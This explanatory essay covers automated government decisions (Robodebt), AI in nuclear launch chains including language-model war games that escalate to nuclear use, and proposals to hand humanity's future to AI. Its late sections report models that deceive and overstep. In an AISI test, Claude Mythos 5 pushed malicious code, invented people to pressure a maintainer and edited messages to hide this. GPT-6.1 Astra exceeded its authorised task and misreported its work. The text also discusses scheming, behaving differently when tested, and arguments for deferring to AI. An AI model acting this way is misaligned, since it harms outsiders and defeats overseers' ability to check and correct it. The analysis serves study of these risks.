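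*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023) describes a later randomised trial of the programme by several of the same researchers. In interviews, people who had received the cash reported better food security and mental health than those who hadn't, but the phone data did not reveal these improvements. A model that can roughly separate poor people from less poor ones may therefore fail to detect when somebody's life gets better or worse. That matters little for a single emergency payment, but it would be a serious fault in a permanent benefit, which has to respond when someone like Jess loses her job.

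### Whether a computer can make a decision

Jess can only appeal against a decision. If a program calculated her debt and no official looked at it, a lawyer could argue that nobody made a decision.

An Australian court faced a similar problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed more than A$1 million in tax and interest. An official typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000, which apparently covered the interest. He paid it. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

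Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. The official had not considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. Justice Kerr disagreed. He reasoned that the legal concept of a decision has to keep up with technology, because computers now do work that once required human thought. He also thought it unfair for an agency to disown what looked like its own decision.

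Kerr's argument about fairness was stronger than the majority's. In this case the majority's rule protected the government from being held to its own letter, though it may sound like a protection against government by computer. If agencies could disown computer-generated letters whenever no official had thought about them, people could never safely rely on one.

Parliaments can give claimants a decision to appeal against by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the department head's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Under these laws, the official who legally made a decision may never have heard of the claimant.

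They also don't make a bad decision lawful. The Federal Court declared in 2019 that averaged income was not enough to satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Jess's debt would therefore have been just as invalid if a clerk had calculated it by hand.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had promised to consider both ideas. In November 2024, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework.

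A narrower reform, to the Privacy Act, is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Agencies and many companies will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer using personal information. Jess might learn from such a policy that a program was involved, but she wouldn't learn how it calculated the A$5,850.

A framework also can't guarantee that officials will read the benefit rules correctly. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a separate practice, income apportionment, in which officials spread earnings across benefit fortnights when the law didn't allow it. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to validate past use of the method. There may be good reasons not to reopen years of old cases, but a right to see the algorithm would have been little comfort to people who did owe money under the unlawful method.

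### Whether human responsibility is enough

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues for keeping people responsible.

1. A public body in a democracy has legitimate power only if those who use it answer, through a chain of officials, to elected representatives.
2. Holding someone to account works only if they respond to penalties. People dislike losing their jobs or their freedom, but an engineer can delete or rewrite any aversion that a program has.
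3. So people must be responsible for everything a public body does, including what it does with AI.

An agency that blames its software creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people don't notice because they mistake the software for a responsible agent. Schmitz and Bryson argue that these sinks result from design choices, and that an agency can avoid them by keeping clear and fair lines of human accountability, making sure people can check the software's results, and using AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability.

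Robodebt is a difficult case for this argument because people were in charge throughout. Ministers approved it, officials ran it, and nobody thought the software was a moral agent. The ministers and officials had enough discretion to stop it. Having a responsible person at every level did not prevent the harm, and it took years to establish what each of them had done.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. In March 2026 it found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime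 minister. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

Morrison's case shows how responsibility can weaken as a decision moves up through government. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission that year, and ministers relied mostly on short summaries. The Commission accepted that he had reasonably trusted his departments' assurance that no new law was needed. That may be fair to him, but it means the elected minister at the top could approve the scheme without understanding its most important feature.

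The two inquiries also disagreed about what officials knew. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had gone away. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that several officials had honestly come to believe it had, partly because staff had long used averaging as a last resort. It blamed much of what went wrong on ignorance of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior manager.

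If that is right, it weakens the second step of Schmitz and Bryson's argument. Penalties can deter an official who knows a scheme is unlawful, but they have much less effect on one who sincerely thinks it is lawful. The findings of corruption also came 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme, by which time both officials had retired. The prospect of such a late and uncertain penalty is unlikely to have worried anyone in 2015.

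None of this supports making the software responsible, since punishment could not have deterred a program from dividing by 26. Robodebt does suggest that the first of Schmitz and Bryson's rules is of little use without the other two, both of which the scheme broke. Officials could easily have checked the program's arithmetic, but it was doing exactly what they had told it to do. They needed to check its results against people's real fortnightly earnings and against the law. The scheme also removed most of the compliance officers' contact with recipients, which removed many chances for somebody to notice that the debts made no sense. Schmitz and Bryson value officials with different outlooks partly because some of them will question instructions.

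An official whose budget depends on a scheme is also a poor judge of whether it is legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped Robodebt in its original form, and that Cabinet should receive such advice with any similar proposal. Publishing the tribunal's decisions would also have helped, because people with debts like Jess's could have cited earlier cases that recipients had won. The recipients were the best check, since they knew when they had been out of work, but the department didn't explain how it had calculated their debts, so many of them couldn't tell what to correct.

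## Nuclear launch decisions

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but these promises still allow that person to rely heavily on software to tell whether an attack has begun.

### From sensor to launch

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. In that time, the country under attack has to detect the missiles, work out whether the warning is real and choose a response.

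| Step | What happens | What AI does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars later track the missiles | Tell missiles from fires, sunlight and other sources of heat |
| Warning | Computers turn the signals into a report of a launch | Combine all the sensors into one report |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the report is real and brief the president | Estimate the size of the attack and its targets |
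| Decision | The president decides whether to strike, and with which plan | Recommend a plan |
| Launch | Crews check that the order is genuine and fire | Retaliate without an order |

Governments say little about which of these uses already exist. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helped to interpret vast streams of data. That could describe anything from reading satellite signals to scheduling maintenance. Kimball also reports that some advocates want automation to help commanders, including the president, choose among options for attack.

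### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite warnings. He had no power to launch anything, but it was his job to tell his superiors whether the country was under attack, and he told them that the system had malfunctioned.

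Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new, he didn't fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, because his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, and Russia has since maintained that one system's warning could never have been enough to start a war. But US-Soviet relations were terrible that month because Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner, and if Petrov had reported a confirmed attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to find the mistake.

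### How often an alarm is right

Petrov had good reason to doubt the computer even before he counted the missiles. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is one in ten thousand, and the system never misses a real attack. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. At these rates a false alarm happens about once every 27 years. A machine that launched at every alarm would start a hundred wars by mistake for each attack it answered, assuming there was anybody left to start the second.

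Small changes to the example make a big difference.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Sensor makes a tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| A separate radar must agree, and wrongly does so 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 91% |
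| Original sensor during a grave crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

A second source of evidence helps much more here than a better sensor, but only if the two sources make mistakes independently. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a fault in it could make both sources show an attack that isn't happening. The last row is more worrying because the sensor is no better, but its alarms have become believable because leaders already expect the worst. If they have misjudged the crisis and the real chance of an attack is still one in a million, 99% of alarms are false.

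The small number of missiles Petrov counted was also evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that his alarm was real then falls from about one in 100 to about one in 5,000. Counting missiles wouldn't always have exposed a false alarm, though. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers discovered the mistake by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

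Engineers can count false alarms, but they can't measure how often a system would miss a real attack, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Engineers therefore have to train and evaluate AI on missile tests and simulations, whereas Waymo could learn from millions of ordinary journeys.

### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other country to handing nuclear retaliation to a machine. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee a counterattack even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. The best-known account of how it operated is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on the system.

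1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch the system on.
2. It would then check whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether the links to the military leadership had gone dead.
3. If both had happened, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch.
4. The officers would fire special rockets that flew over the country, sending launch orders by radio to the missiles that had survived.

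According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders don't know how it works now or whether Russia has added AI to it.

The usual argument for giving AI a role in nuclear launch decisions is that warning times are too short for people to respond. In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president no time to respond, and that the United States should consider an AI system with responses decided in advance. An enemy who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

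A system like Perimeter may also reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Leaders who fear that a first strike will destroy their ability to respond are under pressure to launch as soon as they get a warning. If they know that somebody or something will retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Sunlight on clouds couldn't set off Perimeter by itself, because the system had to detect explosions first.

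A country can get most of this benefit without automation. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they can retaliate hours or days after an attack. Each British prime minister writes four letters to submarine commanders with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. These letters serve much the same purpose as the Soviet Perimeter system. Countries without a secure submarine force have a better argument for automation, but they also tend to have fewer sensors to check a warning. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it may have reassured Soviet generals but can't have done much to deter the Americans.

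AI that only improves warnings is easier to justify. If it identified a launch in ten seconds instead of two minutes, leaders would have nearly two more minutes to think. Admiral Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI in sensing, planning and command will have a "possibly existential" advantage. He also wants to preserve human judgment, but the two aims can conflict. Commanders may use the saved time to respond faster, and their rivals will then feel they have to do the same. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports warnings at a forum on banning nuclear weapons that AI could leave leaders with less time to defuse a crisis.

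### What governments have promised

The promises all mention human control, but they apply it to different parts of the chain.

| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Policy, which a later president can change |
| French and British policy | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Policy |
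| US–China statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | The carrying out of the president's decisions, which must require "positive human actions" | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not legally binding |

Petrov's job shows how much the wording matters, because he informed a decision but didn't make one. France and Britain would have to keep a person in a job like his if they regard that work as critical, and it is hard to see how they could not. The United States and China could give the job to a program and still keep their joint promise, as long as a human leader gave the order to fire. The American statute doesn't clearly protect such a job either, since its reference to human action concerns carrying out the president's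 decisions. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that isn't under meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than the other texts. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will do this. It also mentions automation bias and the danger of false or misleading output. It records promises by only four of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, China, France and Britain.

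Mexico proposed the resolution, which passed in the First Committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea were among the eight against. The full UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained.

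France and Britain voted against a resolution that quotes their own policy with approval. They probably don't want computers to launch their missiles, but the resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which may be hard for governments that rely on them to endorse. Neither country opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the United Nations reports passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against both. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States feared that the broader one would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

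The 2025 resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. On 4 December 2026, at a conference outside the Assembly, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of them nuclear-armed, urged nuclear states to ensure human control. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

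### Language models in war games

Payne tested how language models make nuclear launch decisions by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike.

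On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act. The simulation told only the affected model that the change was accidental.

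Each model played 14 sides, counting both copies in the game against itself. Payne's percentages convert to these numbers.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

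The first column may slightly overstate the use of weapons, because it would count a model that jumped straight to a strategic threat without firing anything. The rates are still alarmingly high. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. In around 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the scenario. It reached tactical nuclear use on only one of the six sides it played without a deadline, but on all eight it played with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every one of those games against other models. It never deliberately chose all-out war, but twice it chose an option so close to it that a simulated accident was enough to start one.

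Payne describes two earlier experiments with similar results. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. In another that year, by Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control.

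All this is weak evidence about real command. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few to estimate the rate of a rare event like all-out war. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. In some, the leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and every game ended with a winner. A model may treat the exercise as a strategy game in which nobody dies. Real leaders have advisers, allies and families, and no government has announced that it wants a chatbot to act as its leader. Newer models may also behave differently.

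The experiments are more useful as a warning about relying on language models for advice. A military that uses a model to draft options should test it under deadlines and with misleading information, and shouldn't assume that a model that is polite in routine work will propose restrained options in a crisis.

### What the human sees

Suppose a president wakes to a screen that reports an attack with 97% confidence, offers three plans for retaliation and shows that eight minutes remain. The president can refuse all three, which keeps every promise that a human will give the final order. But the software has already largely determined the decision by estimating the likelihood of an attack and selecting the plans.

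The program's 97% estimate may greatly overstate the chance of an attack. If the developers trained the program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms, it may have learned to treat the two as equally likely. Evidence that raises even odds to 97% multiplies the odds of an attack by about 32. If the chance of an attack that day was one in a million, the same evidence raises it to only about one in 31,000. Someone who understands the program could explain this, but the screen may not show it, and the president has no time to ask.

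The list of plans matters as much as the warning. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. A president might well pick a plan with that description from a list of three, particularly if the list didn't include waiting for radar confirmation. Radiologists who have read thousands of mammograms still often accept wrong suggestions about them, and no president has ever faced a real nuclear attack.

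Petrov's decision was meaningful because he had grounds to doubt the computer. He could see how many missiles it had reported, he knew the system's weaknesses, and there were radars that didn't depend on it. A program that combined everything into one verdict might have been more accurate than the Soviet satellites, but it would have left him without those grounds. Governments could preserve grounds for doubt by keeping at least one source of warning separate from the software, showing officers where the sensors disagree, and always listing delay as an option. The UN's request that nuclear states publish how they maintain human control is valuable for the same reason, since "a human decides" could describe either Petrov or a president who sees only the program's verdict on a screen.

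An officer also has to be willing to contradict the machine. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. Most officers will be tempted to pass on a false warning, because doing so follows the procedure and they would have to explain themselves if they rejected it. Armed forces that want people to question the software need to protect those who do, even though one of them may someday reject a real warning. A country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after that mistake, but it could not undo a launch made on a false warning.

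## Entrusting humanity's future to more capable AI

Some people who work on AI expect that humanity will have to decide whether to entrust its future to systems more capable than any human expert, a decision they consider even larger than a nuclear launch. They have three different proposals in mind.

| Proposal | What AI would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Find ways to keep later AI systems safe | Decisions about how people should live in the long run |
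| Economy and government | Most work, management and administration | Property, votes and legal authority, at least on paper |
| Guardianship | Work out what is good for humanity and bring it about | Whatever the guardian leaves to them |

People can accept one and reject another. Parents who ask a sitter to childproof the kitchen haven't put the child up for adoption.

### Letting AI do the safety research

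Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly speed up research on making AI more capable, while safety research still depends on a small number of people working at human speed. Using AI for safety research too would help it keep up.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes the usual plan for automating alignment, in which AI agents help build the safety case for each new generation of agents and gradually take over more of the research. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023, when it set up a team to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, but it disbanded the team the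 following year.

Carlsmith points out that people could still supervise such research, checking results as they appear and stepping in when they find a problem. Ryan Greenblatt considers a much bigger handover in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. They would have to remain open to human correction, and people would still decide matters such as how to govern the Earth.

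Carlsmith and Greenblatt set similar conditions for relying on AI in this way.

- **Competence.** Greenblatt's target is a system that matches the best human experts in safety research and in judgment, including on questions where nobody finds out for years who was right. It would have to stay that good through the equivalent of decades of human work.
- **Honesty.** The system must not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Carlsmith warns that a scheming system could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Greenblatt adds that a system also has to make a real effort on tasks that nobody can check.
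- **Evidence that people can check.** Tests have to show how the system will behave after the handover. They can't do this if it behaves differently because it has noticed that it is being tested.

Evidence is the hardest to get. Carlsmith distinguishes research that aims to raise a score, research that experiments or proofs can settle, and conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and would use the results to find better ways of checking the third. But he doubts that AI assistance would enable crowd workers to judge new work in string theory, and human experts may be in much the same position when judging the work of a system smarter than they are.

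Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail catastrophically even if no system is scheming. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. The company behind IDx-DR could compare its program's answers with those of an outside reading centre, but there is no equivalent way to check whether a system that doesn't exist yet will be safe once it has power.

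Greenblatt's best answer is that the first systems needn't be perfect if they make their successors more trustworthy. If each generation has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous successor, the chance of getting through 20 generations safely is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance is about 90%. Greenblatt calls the situation in which systems improve their successors this way a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but says it isn't clear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

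He thinks that with a good start, the AI systems would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even if they were only about a month ahead of outside dangers. But nearly everything depends on that good start, and he thinks deferring to them in a rush would be hugely risky. He would much rather have more time.

Greenblatt also recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. This is good advice, though a company racing its competitors will find it hard to follow. He also describes handing over some tasks while people keep others, which would at least let people discover a mistake while they could still act on it.

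### Letting AI run the economy and government

People could lose control of their future without deciding to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how this could happen without any AI system seizing power.

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
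2. As AI gets better and cheaper than people at most work, organisations that keep using people lose ground to those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Each loss makes others harder to prevent. People with less money have less political influence, for example, and so find it harder to protect what they still have.

Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on workers and what they buy. A general strike could ruin it, so it has to listen to them. If AI companies later pay 90% of the taxes, a strike by everyone else threatens only the remaining 10%. The government may still treat its citizens well, but it would no longer risk financial ruin if it didn't.

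One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could have AI systems working for them. A loyal assistant could warn Jess that a proposed law would cut her benefits, and help her fight it. Norway's government also grew rich on oil without neglecting its citizens. But Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found the oil, and Norwegians still staffed its ministries, courts and army. Assistants would help most if everyone had an equally good one, but large companies could presumably afford better ones than Jess could.

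A more radical objection is that disempowerment might be good for us. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI could become wiser and kinder than people, and faster at making decisions, and should eventually make most of the important ones. The essay compares this to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others. Before any handoff, the systems would need to be free of hidden motives, good at moral philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, consistent, far more intelligent than people, and tested on less important work such as running a company.

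These conditions are demanding, and Bentham's Bulldog shares the fear that AI systems interested only in profit could take over instead. But the comparison with democracy is weak because voters can dismiss their representatives. One of the essay's preferred routes is to give political rights to digital minds, which could become very numerous. If there were ten for every human, humans would have about 9% of the votes and could never regain control on their own.

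The essay replies that digital minds might matter morally too, so a future run by people could disenfranchise far more beings. That would be a strong reason to protect such minds from mistreatment if they can suffer, but it is a much weaker reason to let them govern everyone else, particularly while nobody knows which systems, if any, have experiences.

### Making AI a guardian

A court that appoints a guardian for an orphan can remove a bad one, and the job ends when the child grows up. An AI guardian of humanity would have no court above it, so it would need the right aims from the beginning or some reason to keep accepting correction.

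People often ask for things they wouldn't want if they knew more. For example, someone may choose box A because he believes it contains a diamond that is really in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a highly capable AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

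An AI guardian that acted on the wishes people would have after careful reflection would avoid locking in the moral opinions of one programmer or one century. But those wishes may conflict, which is a serious objection. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that, after such reflection, 50% of people want the greatest total happiness, 30% care only about effects on particular people, and 20% think a new life is good only if it is happy enough. The best world by one of these standards could be nearly worthless or even bad by another. A guardian that acted only where people agreed might then have little to do, and one that did more would have to favor some people's standards over others'.

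People also couldn't check its answer, since a correct conclusion that no living person holds would look much like a mistake. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for staff at the AI company Anthropic, treats the choice between the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's older models, and those of a typical human as close. But nobody can calculate either set of wishes. Yudkowsky himself now wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

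In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off, as Russell and three colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose an action is worth 10 to people if they would approve of it and −10 if they wouldn't. The machine can act at once, or it can first ask a person, who can stop it. If the person stops it, the value is 0.

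| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who is always right | Value of asking someone who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Asking someone who never makes mistakes is always at least as good as acting without asking. But people make mistakes, and in this example the machine does better by ignoring them once its confidence exceeds their reliability.

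The same arithmetic explains why review by a radiologist can make a very good program's results worse. It would be fine for a confident machine to stop listening to people if its confidence were always justified. But a machine that has misunderstood human preferences may be confident and wrong, and it will then stop listening just when people most need it to. Yudkowsky calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference, because a machine that thinks it has learned all it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them. Russell wants designers to ensure that the machine never rules out any possible preferences. That helps, but it may not keep the machine uncertain enough to obey somebody it considers mistaken.

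### How leading models behaved in 2026

Companies already use their AI models for research, though nobody has proposed entrusting humanity's future to a current model. The models' behavior gives some idea of whether they meet the conditions for doing research with less supervision.

The *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes a July test in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off their makers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

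| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. It said that attempts in several cases had failed only narrowly, because a person was paying attention.

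The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't finish the task without going beyond what AISI intended, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone, though an employer doesn't expect to have to tell a new assistant not to deceive strangers. The percentages are rough, partly because one agent left material online that later ones used, so the runs weren't independent.

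AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less strikingly.

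Asking an AI system questions may not reveal whether it is honest. Mythos 5, for example, could correctly say that an action is harmful and still take it.

Newer Claude models behaved better in the simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models more often notice that they are being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real work, but if the models are only better at recognising tests, their better behaviour may not carry over, and the results would fail Greenblatt's condition on evidence.

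In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model in two tests, one on staying within its authorised task and the other on reporting what it had done.

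OpenAI found these faults before release and gave up a launch because of them, which is encouraging. But a more advanced model was less honest than its predecessor, and the plan for automating safety research needs each generation to be at least as trustworthy as the last. OpenAI also chose the tests and the pass mark. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, the model can end up good at those tests and not much more honest elsewhere, which is why Greenblatt warns against overfitting to them.

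There may also be less time for checking. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the 11-week assessment, for which METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

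The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

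If the pace of progress has doubled, a model that would have been a year away is now six months away, and a three-month evaluation takes half of that time instead of a quarter. Companies may also be slow to notice that they have reached a danger point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

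The evidence suggests that AI is becoming competent at research much faster than people are learning to verify its honesty. This supports using AI for safety research that people can check by experiment, but not letting AI systems choose the research, judge the results and build their successors. Making an AI humanity's guardian would require far stronger evidence still.

### Those who would refuse

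The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did the most to create modern AI.

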